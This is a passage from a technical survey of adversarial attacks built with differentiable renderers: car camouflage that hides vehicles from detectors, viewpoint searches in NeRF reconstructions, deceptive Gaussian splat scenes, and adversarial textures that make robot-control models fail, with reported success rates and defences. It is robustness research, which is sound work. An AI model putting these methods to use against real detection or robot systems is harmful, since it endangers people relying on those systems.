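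Zeng and colleagues explain the differences among the first three rows by how local each change is. Altering one surface direction affects one pixel, while altering the light or the material affects many pixels together, so the attacker can't adjust them separately. The number of parameters can therefore overstate the attacker's control. A detailed map of the light may contain thousands of numbers, but on a matte object most of their effects blur together. Liu and colleagues' renderer, for example, has only 31 useful lighting values per colour channel.

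In a related test, Zeng and colleagues took ordinary pixel attacks and looked for surface normals, lighting and materials that would reproduce the altered images. AlexNet still gave the wrong label in only eight of the 233 cases. Evidently, an attacker who can change only the scene cannot produce most of the pixel patterns that fool a classifier.

The results were similar for a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Changes to the surface directions led it to a wrong answer 83.7% of the time, while the Blender search succeeded on 22 of 100 scenes. The Blender attacks had so few parameters, however, that Zeng and colleagues could switch each group on and off to see what had caused a failure. In one image, rotation alone had almost no effect, but adding it to a colour change lowered the classifier's confidence by a further 26%.

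### Painting a whole car

Texture attacks later moved from small test objects to vehicles. In *FCA* (full-coverage camouflage attack), Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used the Neural Mesh Renderer to paint a car everywhere except its glass, tyres and lights.

They started from 12,500 images of a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, each with a known camera position. For each image, the renderer draws the painted car from the same position, and a second network marks which pixels belong to the original car. With $m$ equal to 1 on those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the program combines the painted car $O$ with the simulator's image $I$:

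$$I_{\text{adv}} = m \cdot O + (1-m)\cdot I$$

YOLOv3 then runs on each image to detect the car. The loss sums the overlap between the predicted box and the true one, the model's confidence score for the box containing an object, and the probability of the label "car". A smoothness term penalizes speckled paint. The gradient passes back through the renderer to the texture, which is the same in every image.

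At a fixed pose, even an ordinary renderer can supply this gradient after a small change. The attack in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a renderer modified to output the texture position that each pixel came from.

Earlier attackers who used the CARLA simulator could not get gradients from it. According to Wang and colleagues, the CAMOU method trained a second network to imitate the simulator and detector together, then attacked that network. Another method searched for a small pattern by trial and error. Both repeated one pattern over the whole car, so they had fewer values to find. A third method, DAS, used gradients from a neural renderer but painted only the roof, bonnet and doors, so Wang and colleagues also made a version that covers the whole car.

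The table shows the percentage of images in which detectors still found the car, averaged over four detectors not used in designing FCA. For the last column, Wang and colleagues printed the patterns, stuck them on a toy car and photographed it.

| Camouflage | Gradient through a renderer | Simulator | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.2% | 91.0% |
| CAMOU | No | 73.5% | 52.8% |
| DAS | Yes | 68.4% | 71.4% |
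| DAS, full coverage | Yes | 53.5% | 56.8% |
| FCA | Yes | 31.4% | 37.0% |

FCA was clearly the most effective, but the gradient doesn't account for all of its advantage. Painting the whole car instead of part of it lowered DAS's figure by about 15 points, and FCA, which used a different loss and inserted the car into the image differently, had a figure another 20 points lower. On the toy car, CAMOU did slightly better than full-coverage DAS, even though CAMOU had no gradient through the simulator.

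In another test, Wang and colleagues started the texture search from random noise, from a blank texture and from the car's original paint. On each detector, the final success rates were within 6.4 percentage points of one another. A gradient search for a pose depends much more on where it starts.

Texture attacks also work with renderers that don't treat edges specially. Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization*, set PyTorch3D's edge blur to zero and let only the nearest triangle colour each pixel. They attacked six classifiers at once, then applied the textures to a tank and tested them on 18 ImageNet models. Average accuracy was 73.4% with the original texture and between 0.1% and 8.7% with the six adversarial ones. Each texture took about three seconds to make. Wrapping a photograph of a banana around the tank rarely put "banana"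 among a model's top five labels, so the gradient-based optimization did more than copy a picture of the target.

More recent work changes only textures. *Tex3D* (2026) attacks robot-control models by changing the surfaces of objects, and *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) uses the same method against programs that cheat at video games.

### Why the number of parameters matters

For smooth, bowl-shaped functions of $P$ parameters, the best methods that use only the function's values need about $P$ times as much computation as the best gradient methods, according to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). Changing all the parameters at once in a random direction takes little computation per step, but *A Unified Zeroth-Order Optimization Framework via Oblivious Randomized Sketching* (2025) notes that the known guarantees for this method still require a number of evaluations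 proportional to $P$. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) explains that whether a better method could avoid the extra computation is partly an open problem. These results are only a rough guide to attacks, because a classifier's loss is not bowl-shaped.

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) suggests using the gradient when computing it once takes much less work than $P$ evaluations. Redner's gradients took 10 to 20 times as long as an ordinary render, so on rendering time alone they become worthwhile at around 10 to 20 parameters, slightly more than the six that define a pose. The Neural Mesh Renderer was several orders of magnitude slower than ModernGL, which puts its threshold in the hundreds or thousands of parameters.

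Shape and texture attacks usually have far too many parameters for finite differences to be practical. With central differences, the 5,000 iterations of a MeshAdv attack on a mesh with 10,000 vertices would take 300 million renders. Even at Nugent and Deng's rate of 870 renders a second, one attack would take about four days, and MeshAdv made thousands.

Random search also becomes less effective as the number of parameters grows. With six parameters, the best of 100 small steps in random directions gives an expected improvement about 85% as large as that from a gradient step of the same length, but this falls to about 1.5% with 30,000 parameters. A random pose search can also jump to a completely different view, whereas large random changes to 30,000 coordinates would destroy the object's shape.

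The published attacks follow this pattern fairly closely. Hull and colleagues count 15 attacks on texture, seven on geometry, five on pose, two on illumination and one on sensors. The total exceeds the 24 attack papers in their survey because some papers change more than one of these. The pose group includes work by Zeng and colleagues, who changed rotation and translation only by finite differences in Blender. The sensor attack rotates the camera around a reconstructed face until a recognition system accepts the face as someone else's, so it could count as a sixth attack on pose.

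## Searching for adversarial viewpoints in scenes reconstructed from photographs

Most of the attacks described so far start from a hand-modelled mesh. Finding the camera angles at which a network misclassifies a particular real bus requires a 3D copy of that bus, which neural radiance fields and Gaussian splatting can make from ordinary photographs. Surfaces in these copies have soft edges, so a viewpoint search should be able to use the exact gradient of an image. However, *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022), an early search of this kind, estimates its gradient by sampling.

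### Two ways to turn photographs into a scene

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour $c$ and a density $\tau$, which measures how strongly the point blocks light. To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at a series of points spaced $\delta$ apart, and blends their colours:

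$$\hat C = \sum_i T_i\,(1 - e^{-\tau_i\delta_i})\,c_i, \qquad T_i = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j<i}\tau_j\delta_j\Big)$$

The factor $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past the points in front. To fit the network, the program renders the views in the photographs and uses gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between rendered and photographed pixels. This requires the camera's position for each photograph. Surfaces end up as thin zones of high density. A point with $\tau\delta = 0.7$ blocks about half of the light that reaches it, so when the camera moves and a ray slides from empty space into such a zone, the pixel's colour changes gradually instead of jumping as it would in a mesh renderer.

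Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large set of soft, partly transparent blobs. According to *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the program starts from a cloud of points computed from the photographs, then uses gradient descent to adjust each blob's position, size, rotation, transparency and colour until the renders match the photographs. The colour can vary with the viewing direction, so shiny surfaces can look right from several sides. Each blob stores this variation as amounts of spherical harmonics, patterns on a sphere that attackers have also used to describe light. The blobs fade out towards their edges and the patterns vary slowly with angle, so the image changes smoothly as the camera moves, except for small jumps when two overlapping blobs swap depth order.

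### A range of viewpoints instead of one

ViewFool describes the camera by six numbers $v$, three angles and three shifts. It looks for a probability distribution $p$ over viewpoints, such that a viewpoint drawn from it is likely to fool the classifier $f$:

$$\max_{p}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(R(v)),\, y)\big] + \lambda\, H(p)$$

Here $R(v)$ is the rendered image, $y$ is the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the distribution spreads out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on a single viewpoint, because the average loss over several viewpoints can't exceed the loss at the worst one.

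Dong and colleagues want a range of viewpoints for two reasons. Nobody can hold a camera at exactly the chosen viewpoint, so the neighbouring views have to fool the network too. A reconstruction also differs slightly from the real object. That difference might fool a network by accident in one image, but it is unlikely to do so across a range of views.

The distribution is a bell curve for each of the six numbers, passed through a function that keeps the result within set limits:

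$$v = a\tanh(u) + b, \qquad u = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise, $a$ and $b$ fix the limits, and the search adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The camera starts 4 units from the object and can shift by at most one unit along any axis, so the object never shrinks to a speck as it often did in *Strike (with) a Pose*.

A larger weight $\lambda$ widens the range of sampled views but makes them less likely to fool the network. Against ResNet-50, the angle around the object had a standard deviation of 4.6 degrees without the entropy term, and 92.0% of the sampled views fooled the network. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the standard deviation rose to 21.6 degrees and the success rate fell only to 88.8%. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 increased the standard deviation only slightly, to 23.9 degrees, and lowered the success rate to 77.0%.

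### Why ViewFool samples its gradient

A NeRF is differentiable, so backpropagation could in principle compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Dong and colleagues found that this takes more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for one image of 400 × 400 pixels with 128 points on each ray. Rendering that image takes about 20 million runs of the NeRF network, and backpropagation stores intermediate results from all of them.

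ViewFool therefore uses natural evolution strategies, a method that needs only the value of the loss at randomly drawn viewpoints. The update for the mean is

$$\nabla_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\,\mathcal{L}\cdot\sigma\varepsilon \;-\; 2\lambda\tanh(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\big]$$

For example, with one camera number, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0$, a sample at $\varepsilon = 1$ might give a loss of 3 and a sample at $\varepsilon = -1$ a loss of 1. The estimate is then $(3 \times 0.2 - 1 \times 0.2)/2 = 0.2$, so the mean moves towards the viewpoint with the higher loss. A similar rule widens the distribution if samples far from the mean have higher losses and narrows it if samples near the mean do. Only the derivative of the entropy term is exact, and that term involves neither the renderer nor the classifier.

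Apart from a scaling factor, the first part of the update is the estimate $\hat g_0$ that Suh and colleagues compared with simulator gradients. This estimate doesn't require access to the classifier's weights. For each object, fitting the NeRF took 6.5 hours, and the search then took about 4.5 hours on one graphics card, with 100 steps of 50 renders each. At more than three seconds per render, the search was far slower than one with a mesh and an ordinary renderer.

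Limited memory did not have to rule out backpropagation. The chain rule allows a program to render the image once without storing intermediate values, compute the gradient of the loss for each pixel, and then re-render the rays and backpropagate through them a few at a time. This would require rendering everything twice, plus the backward passes. Dong and colleagues report no comparison between ViewFool's sampling and exact gradients, so their results don't show whether exact gradients would have found adversarial viewpoints faster or slower.

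Hull and colleagues survey attacks that use differentiable rendering, and they illustrate pose attacks with three works: *Strike (with) a Pose*, the Blender attacks by Zeng and colleagues, and ViewFool. The successful pose searches in all three needed only ordinary forward renders.

### Success rates

Dong and colleagues ran their main tests on 100 3D models from an online library, which let them check each result against the original model. They fitted a NeRF to 100 rendered views of each object and attacked two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table shows how often the classifiers were wrong when the camera could both turn and shift. The "central view" is the view at the middle of the distribution that the search found.

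| Network and method | Sampled views | Central view, NeRF | Central view, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random views | 54.0% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, no entropy term | 92.0% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16, random views | 47.5% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16, no entropy term | 85.0% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 82.1% | 92% | 88% |

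The rows that Dong and colleagues label "random search" give the average error over 100 random views of each object, whereas a real random search would keep the worst view. When about half of all random views fool the network, keeping the worst of 5,000 would probably find a failure for nearly every object. The table does show that ViewFool finds regions where failures are much more common than average, which is harder than finding one bad view.

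Compared with random views, ViewFool's search raises the error rate more for stronger networks. In a follow-up, *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran ViewFool against four classifiers. Random views fooled EfficientNet-B0 79% of the time, and ViewFool raised this to 96%. The stronger Swin-B, a transformer, got only 20% of random views wrong, but ViewFool's views fooled it 74% of the time. A network with a low error rate on random views can evidently still fail across large regions of viewpoints.

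Viewpoints found against ResNet-50 with the entropy term also transferred to nine other networks, fooling them between about 60% and 90% of the time. The lowest rate, 59.6% for Swin-B, is still about three times that network's error on random views in the later study, although the two studies used different objects.

### Tests with a phone camera

For a test on real objects, Dong and colleagues took 100 photographs of each of eight objects with a phone, fitted a NeRF and searched for a distribution that fooled ResNet-50. They then filmed the object from around the central viewpoint and classified 100 frames of the video. (The two warplanes and the school bus were presumably toys, since they stood on white paper.)

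| Object | Frames misclassified |
|---|---|
| Warplane 1 | 100% |
| Warplane 2 | 81% |
| Pineapple | 95% |
| School bus | 100% |
| Keyboard | 100% |
| Shoe | 100% |
| French loaf | 99% |
| Orange | 0% |

The orange was never misclassified, probably because it looks much the same from every side, like the soccer balls that were easy to classify in *Strike (with) a Pose*. The other seven results are good evidence that a viewpoint found in a reconstruction can fool a network shown the real object. But Dong and colleagues did not film the objects from random angles for comparison, so the test doesn't show how much the search contributed. If about half of random views would have fooled ResNet-50, as with the 3D models, a few of the objects might have been misclassified without any search.

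ResNet-50 classified the NeRF's image of the school bus as a harmonica with 99.6% confidence. In the sample photographs of the real bus from nearby angles, it made the same mistake with 39% to 69% confidence, so much of the confidence in the NeRF image came from the reconstruction.

### When the reconstruction is at fault

A NeRF is fitted only to the views in its photographs. Renders from viewpoints farther away are extrapolated and can include blur, floating specks or missing parts. If these artifacts confuse the classifier, a search for the highest loss will move towards the viewpoints that show them. The reconstruction then causes the failure, which would not occur with the real object.

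The last two columns of the ViewFool table give a rough measure of the problem. With the entropy term, 98 of the 100 central views fooled ResNet-50 when rendered by the NeRF, but only 91 did when rendered from the original 3D model, so at least seven of the failures were false alarms. When the camera could shift but not turn, the numbers were 67 and 46, so nearly a third of the failures were false. For ViT-B/16, they were 59 and 32, so nearly half were false. Shifting the camera reveals few unfamiliar sides of an object, so genuine failures are rarer and flaws in the reconstruction cause a larger share of the failures found. The shifts may also have moved the camera away from where the original pictures were taken.

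The entropy term reduced the gap when the camera could turn. With both turning and shifting, the gap for ViT-B/16 fell from 14 percentage points to 4. But with shifting alone, the gap grew slightly for both networks. Dong and colleagues ran each search once on 100 objects, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Reconstruction errors are large by the standards of adversarial examples. The accuracy figures that Dong and colleagues list for each NeRF imply a typical error per pixel of about two of the 255 brightness levels for a letter opener and 16 for a typewriter keyboard. The colour changes that *MeshAdv* used to make a classifier give a chosen answer averaged about three levels. Reconstruction errors aren't chosen to fool a classifier, so they do far less damage than a deliberate change of the same size, but a search over thousands of views can find those where the errors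 happen to cause a mistake.

A tester can check whether a failure is real by photographing the actual object from the same angle, but sometimes that is impossible. Dong and colleagues also fitted NeRFs to ten videos from Objectron, a public collection of user-filmed videos of everyday objects, and for each one found a viewpoint that fooled ResNet-50. They had neither the objects nor 3D models of them, so nobody can tell how many of the failures were real.

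The risk is greater when a program starts from a single picture and must generate the unseen far side of the object. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2024) describes a search of this kind against vision-language models, which take both images and text. It uses a generative model to show the object in new poses and adds a naturalness score to keep the search away from images with invented or implausible parts.

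### The ImageNet-V benchmark

The ViewFool experiments took about 500 GPU-days in total. Dong and colleagues published a fixed set of images, ImageNet-V, so that others would not have to repeat the search for every new network. It contains 100 views of each of the 100 objects on a white background, drawn from the distributions that fooled ResNet-50.

They tested 40 classifiers on ImageNet-V, and none reached 50% accuracy, though most scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects. The best, a very large transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, scored 49.85%. Larger networks did better than smaller ones of the same design, and transformers did better than older designs. Training against pixel attacks or with artificially distorted photographs did not help, although it helps with other kinds of altered images.

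The search chose ImageNet-V's images because they fooled ResNet-50, and similar networks tend to make the same mistakes, so the images don't compare all networks fairly. They also show views known to be difficult, so a network's average error over all views would be lower than its error on ImageNet-V.

### Training against adversarial viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues tested whether training on unusual views helps. They used 1,000 3D models, ten from each of 100 ImageNet classes, training on nine objects per class and testing on the tenth.

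Their method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), alternates between searching for viewpoints that fool the current network and training the network on them. ViewFool was too slow for this and found only one region of such viewpoints per object. Ruan and colleagues switched to a faster kind of NeRF and a mixture of 15 Gaussians, which can cover several regions. In each round they updated the viewpoints for only one object per class, and they let objects of the same class share viewpoints, because angles that make one sofa hard to recognise tend to do the same for other sofas. They again estimated the gradient by sampling to save memory. An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), reports that the new search is 160 times as fast as ViewFool.

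The table gives accuracy on the held-out objects, seen from viewpoints that the new search chose to fool each trained network.

| Extra training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Renders from common views | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Renders from random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial views (VIAT) | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs hardly changed. Random renders alone account for about half of ResNet-50's improvement and about 70% of ViT-B/16's, and the rest comes from the search.

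These gains on unseen objects are far larger than AlexNet's in *Strike (with) a Pose*. Training on nine objects per class seems to have helped a lot, though the networks and pose ranges also differ between the studies.

Much of the gain disappears on real photographs. On five kinds of object from Objectron, ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.2%. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Even on ImageNet-V, whose objects are also synthetic, it rose only from 28.2% to 39.0%. The network seems to have learned something general about viewpoint, but also a lot that is specific to one set of 3D models and how they look when rendered.

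Ruan and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, ImageNet-V+, with 100,000 adversarial views. The best ordinary network scored 29.4%, and their VIAT-trained ViT-B/16 scored 75.5%. This comparison overstates VIAT's advantage for two reasons. The benchmark, like the training collection, has 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 classes, so their network had probably seen most of them. Their network was also trained on only those 100 classes, so it had fewer wrong labels to choose from.

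### Models that learn from images and captions

Many newer vision systems learn from huge collections of captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of labels. The best known, OpenAI's CLIP, classifies an image by finding the name that matches it best. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested several such models on ImageNet photographs and both viewpoint benchmarks.

| Model (all of the same size) | ImageNet | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ |
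|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 75.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 75.2% | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| EVA-CLIP | 79.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| MetaCLIP | 79.1% | 77.3% | 66.4% |

MetaCLIP scores 77.3% on ImageNet-V, far above the best result in 2022, which was 49.85%. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because a CLIP-type model's accuracy depends on how many names it can choose from. But the scores of the four models in the table also differ widely, and MetaCLIP beats OpenAI's original CLIP by 17 points on ImageNet-V and only four on ordinary photographs. Better training data and methods seem to help particularly with unusual views.

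Weaknesses in an image encoder carry over to systems built on it. The chatbot LLaVA, for example, uses OpenAI's CLIP as its encoder. In an automatic evaluation, LLaVA's larger version named the object correctly in about 61% of its captions for a standard set of synthetic views and in 33% for ImageNet-V+.

Omniview-Tuning tries to fix this without a renderer in the training loop. Retraining one ResNet-50 with VIAT took about 400 GPU hours, so the method would be impractical for much larger models. Ruan and colleagues instead collected 4.6 million captioned images showing about 95,000 objects from many sides. For each object, they found the five views whose internal representations were farthest from the object's average and trained the model to bring those representations closer to it.

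The smallest OpenCLIP model gained 22.4 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V+, but only 7.5 on ImageNet-V, 5.9 on photographs of objects in unusual poses and 2.4 on MIRO, another multi-view collection. The training images included the 3D models from the VIAT study, which may explain the larger gain on ImageNet-V+. The strongest model, MetaCLIP, gained only 1.8 points on average over the four tests.

### How far the 2019 findings still hold

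Ollikka and colleagues also gave their two-choice test of rotated objects to seven vision-language models available in 2024. Guessing would score 50%.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
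| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The two Gemini models did about as well as people, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse than the 67.1% average for ordinary image classifiers. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, possibly because any answer other than the two names offered counted as wrong. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may reconsider the image in light of the two names, as people can, or that Gemini's training data may have been different. The first explanation can't account for the results by itself, since all the chatbots saw the names.

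All these models have since had several successors, and nobody appears to have published the same kind of test for models from 2025 or 2026. Recent work on viewpoint measures other skills. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models judged how far a task had progressed by comparing an image with a demonstration. Most did substantially worse when the demonstration came from a different camera angle. GPT-5's error score rose from 14.6 to 20.5, while a second measure stayed at 89.4. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested whether models could tell how the camera had moved between two pictures. They often did worse than guessing, and even the best did worse than SIFT, a much older method that matches small details between images. A model can fail at these tasks and still recognise a chair from below, so neither result is strong evidence about adversarial poses.

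New viewpoints had a smaller effect in *G3VLA* (2026), where a robot-control model trained with 16 camera positions completed 86.1% of its simulated tasks from those positions and 80.6% from eight new ones. Extra training on 3D geometry raised these figures to 89.1% and 87.0%.

The central finding of 2019 still holds for classifiers trained on ImageNet, since every network in the ImageNet-V tests lost much of its accuracy on unusual views. By 2024, however, at least two models had matched people on randomly rotated objects, so the finding does not hold for vision models in general. Today's leading models very likely do at least as well as those two, though direct evidence is missing.

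It is less clear how well such models would withstand a deliberate search. Swin-B classified 80% of random views correctly, but ViewFool found regions where it failed on three out of four views. The two-choice test used 96 rotated images, too few to reveal rare failures, and they came from a search that targeted a different network. ViewFool needs only a score for the correct answer, so a tester could apply it to any model that reports one.

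### Splats that look different from different sides

People share and edit Gaussian splat scenes as files, and the colours in a scene can depend on the viewing direction. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull and colleagues show that an attacker can use this dependence to hide a false appearance in a scene. They fitted a splat scene to images in which a car showed its normal paint from most sides, a road surface from above and a stop sign from directly behind. Someone inspecting the scene from street level would not see the road surface, and would see the stop sign only from behind the car.

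The object detector YOLOv8 found the car in 80 of 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of 80 views from above. The second figure probably overstates the effect, because detectors trained on everyday photographs often miss cars seen from above anyway, and the paper gives no result for an unaltered car from that angle.

In *ComplicitSplat*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) altered finished scenes without the original photographs or access to any detector. They used an image generator to repaint some of the rendered views, then fitted the splats to the repainted images in the ordinary way. They counted only the views in which a detector had found the unaltered object. Across six detectors, a car disguised as grass escaped detection in 65% of the targeted views, and one disguised as road in 51%. A stop sign with a clock face fooled the detectors in 59% of the views, and one with a soccer-ball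 pattern in 40%. Hull and colleagues also tested two defences, which they had to rebuild from the published descriptions. These restored on average only 6% and 3% of the lost detections.

This attack uses the renderer's gradient only to make a scene match a set of images, which is what researchers designed these renderers to do. The earlier paper also tested a white-box version that uses the gradient of a detector's loss to change the colours of the splats. In one example, the detector Faster R-CNN labelled a car as a person after 11 steps. Like the texture attacks on meshes, the white-box version changes thousands of colours at a fixed viewpoint.

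Colours that vary with direction add little to the attack's ability to fool the detector. Each splat normally stores 27 colour numbers. Hull and colleagues cut these to three, so that each splat had the same colour from every direction, and the disguise seen from above worked about as well. YOLOv8's average precision fell from 0.31 to 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the full version. A car's roof is hardly visible from the street, so fixed paint on the roof would achieve most of the same effect. Varying colours mainly help keep the disguise from showing in other views.

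The attack alters the splat scene, not a real car. Hull and colleagues leave physical copies to later work, and ordinary paint could not reproduce colours that change with the viewing angle. The attack threatens people who download splat scenes from strangers and use them to train robots or test self-driving systems in simulation.

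## Carrying attacks from a differentiable renderer to simulators and real objects

A texture that fools a network in one renderer must also work in a simulator, or on a printed object in front of a camera. The render gap is the difference between a rendered image and the image that another renderer or a real camera would produce for the same scene. Because of this gap, about 40% of *MeshAdv*'s shapes stopped fooling the classifier in a second renderer. Alcorn and colleagues also could not fully match their two renderers in 2019.

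The gap is hard to avoid because driving simulators such as CARLA draw realistic weather, shadows and moving traffic but return no gradients, whereas differentiable renderers return gradients but can't simulate complex weather or physics. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) describes this divide as long-standing. Many attackers have therefore put a plain green panel in the simulated scene and pasted their pattern over the green pixels afterwards. A pasted pattern stays bright in shade and fog, and an error of a couple of pixels in locating the panel changes how the pattern looks from frame to frame.

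Most of the 2026 attacks on robots and vehicles draw only the target object with a differentiable renderer and use a mask to insert it into the simulator's image, as FCA did with its painted car. The simulator supplies the pose and usually the mask, and the gradient reaches the texture only through the pixels inside the mask. Because the mask stays fixed, the gradient leaves out the movement of the object's outline, which a texture attack doesn't need but a complete pose gradient would have to include.

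### Averaging over viewpoints and lighting

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* introduced expectation over transformation, the usual way to make one texture work from many camera angles, and used it to make what it describes as the first physical 3D adversarial objects. The attacker chooses a range of conditions in advance and looks for the texture $T$ with the lowest average loss over them:

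$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}_{g\sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(g(T))\big]$$

Each transformation $g$ is one random draw of camera angle, distance and lighting, followed by rendering. The distribution $D$ doesn't depend on the texture, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_T\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(g(T))\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_T\, \mathcal{L}(g_i(T))$$

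At each step the program renders the object under a few random conditions, including random poses, and averages the resulting gradients. It does not take a derivative with respect to pose. ViewFool also averages over viewpoints, but it keeps the texture fixed and adjusts the distribution of viewpoints.

Suppose that with one texture, a detector's confidence that a car is present is 0.1 from the front and 0.9 from the side, and with a second texture it is 0.4 from both. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so the method ranks the second texture higher. A third texture that gives 0.0 from the front and 0.7 from the side averages 0.35 and ranks above both, even though the detector still finds the car easily from the side.

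### UNDREAM: images from one program, gradients from another

Phute and colleagues' system, UNDREAM, uses Unreal Engine 5, the graphics engine behind many simulators, to draw a sequence of frames with the current texture already on the object, so no pasting is needed. Backpropagation through the target network gives the gradient of its loss with respect to each pixel. UNDREAM copies the object and camera positions for each frame into Mitsuba, which carries these gradients back to the texture. UNDREAM then updates the texture, the only thing the attack changes. It applies the new texture to the object in Unreal and repeats the cycle.

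The image therefore comes from Unreal and its derivative from Mitsuba, much as the Neural Mesh Renderer draws an ordinary image but uses a different rule in the backward pass. Suppose a spot on the object is in shade in Unreal and shows 30% of its texture's brightness, while the Mitsuba copy lights it at 80%. Its gradient then has the right sign but is 2.7 times too large. If the spot appears in only one frame, this error doesn't affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. If it appears in several frames, and the gradients from some favor brightening it while others favor darkening it, errors in their sizes can reverse the sign of the combined gradient.

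Phute and colleagues tested the system on DETR, an object detector. When each colour value could change by up to 50 of 255 levels, a repeated gradient attack lowered classification accuracy from 100% to 33.0% and the detection score, mean average precision, from 100 to 45.3. With no limit on the colours, these fell to 9.5% and 14.3. (Their text gives the lowest detection score as 6.9, which isn't in their tables.) They report no results for random textures, a comparison that would matter most at the largest colour changes, where any garish repainting might confuse the detector. They also don't test patterns optimised outside the simulator, so they can't show how much joining the two programs helps. They did no physical tests.

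Much of the same team later tested attacks under more varied conditions. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) combines ten scene-and-object pairs with nine kinds of weather, five camera paths, three detectors and four attack algorithms, for a total of 5,400 combinations. Three older car camouflages, CAMOU, RAUCA and FCA, all became less effective when tested in varied weather and along continuous camera paths.

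They also ran their own attack on a sample of 100 combinations. The detector missed the object in 14 of these even without an attack. Counting every missed object as a success would credit the attack with those failures, so the team reports average precision instead.

### Tex3D and robot arms

*Tex3D* attacks vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot arm's next movement. MuJoCo, a physics simulator, runs the task and draws the scene. Nvdiffrast, the differentiable rasterizer from Laine and colleagues, draws the object under attack, using MuJoCo's pose, camera and light settings.

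The attack sets one colour per vertex and blends the colours between vertices, which gives it fewer values to optimize than a full texture image and makes the pattern smoother. Its loss measures how much the arm's movement differs from the movement the model would have produced with the original object. Frames in which the view changes abruptly get more weight. In one sample run, the moment of grasping had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the task had a weight of 0.20. Pose, viewpoint and distance vary only at random, through expectation over transformation.

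The table gives the share of simulated tasks that failed, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Robot model | Original object | Random noise on the object | Tex3D texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

To check that the mixed images were not themselves confusing the robot, the experimenters compared them with plain MuJoCo images of the original object. OpenVLA's failure rate differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. This is a lenient test of the render gap, because an ordinary texture doesn't depend on fine detail as an adversarial one may. The ablations are more informative. Without the matched lighting, the failure rate the attack caused in OpenVLA dropped from 88.1% to 76.8%, and without the matched geometry it dropped to 65.8%. Both are still far above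 24.1%, so the attack tolerates a fair amount of mismatch, though it becomes less effective.

For a physical test, the team 3D-printed objects for a Franka Panda arm with one camera. The arm failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with the adversarial objects. With a flat printed patch, it failed in 40.8% to 50.8% of trials, or 49.8% to 56.6% when the patch's design also used expectation over transformation.

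### Measuring the gap with a tablecloth

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the render gap directly in *RefCloth*, a later attack on similar robot models. They designed a pattern for a 60 × 40 cm tablecloth using OpenVLA-OFT and a differentiable renderer, then tested it in MuJoCo on $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$. They first rendered a plain cloth with both programs and found that the network's internal features differed by between 8.58% and 25.74%.

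Such an offset can mislead the search. The attack tries to move $z_R(T)$, the features of the differentiable renderer's image, as far as possible from a clean reference. If the reference comes from the simulator, the objective is

$$\lVert z_R(T) - z_{\text{sim}}\rVert^2 = \lVert d + b\rVert^2$$

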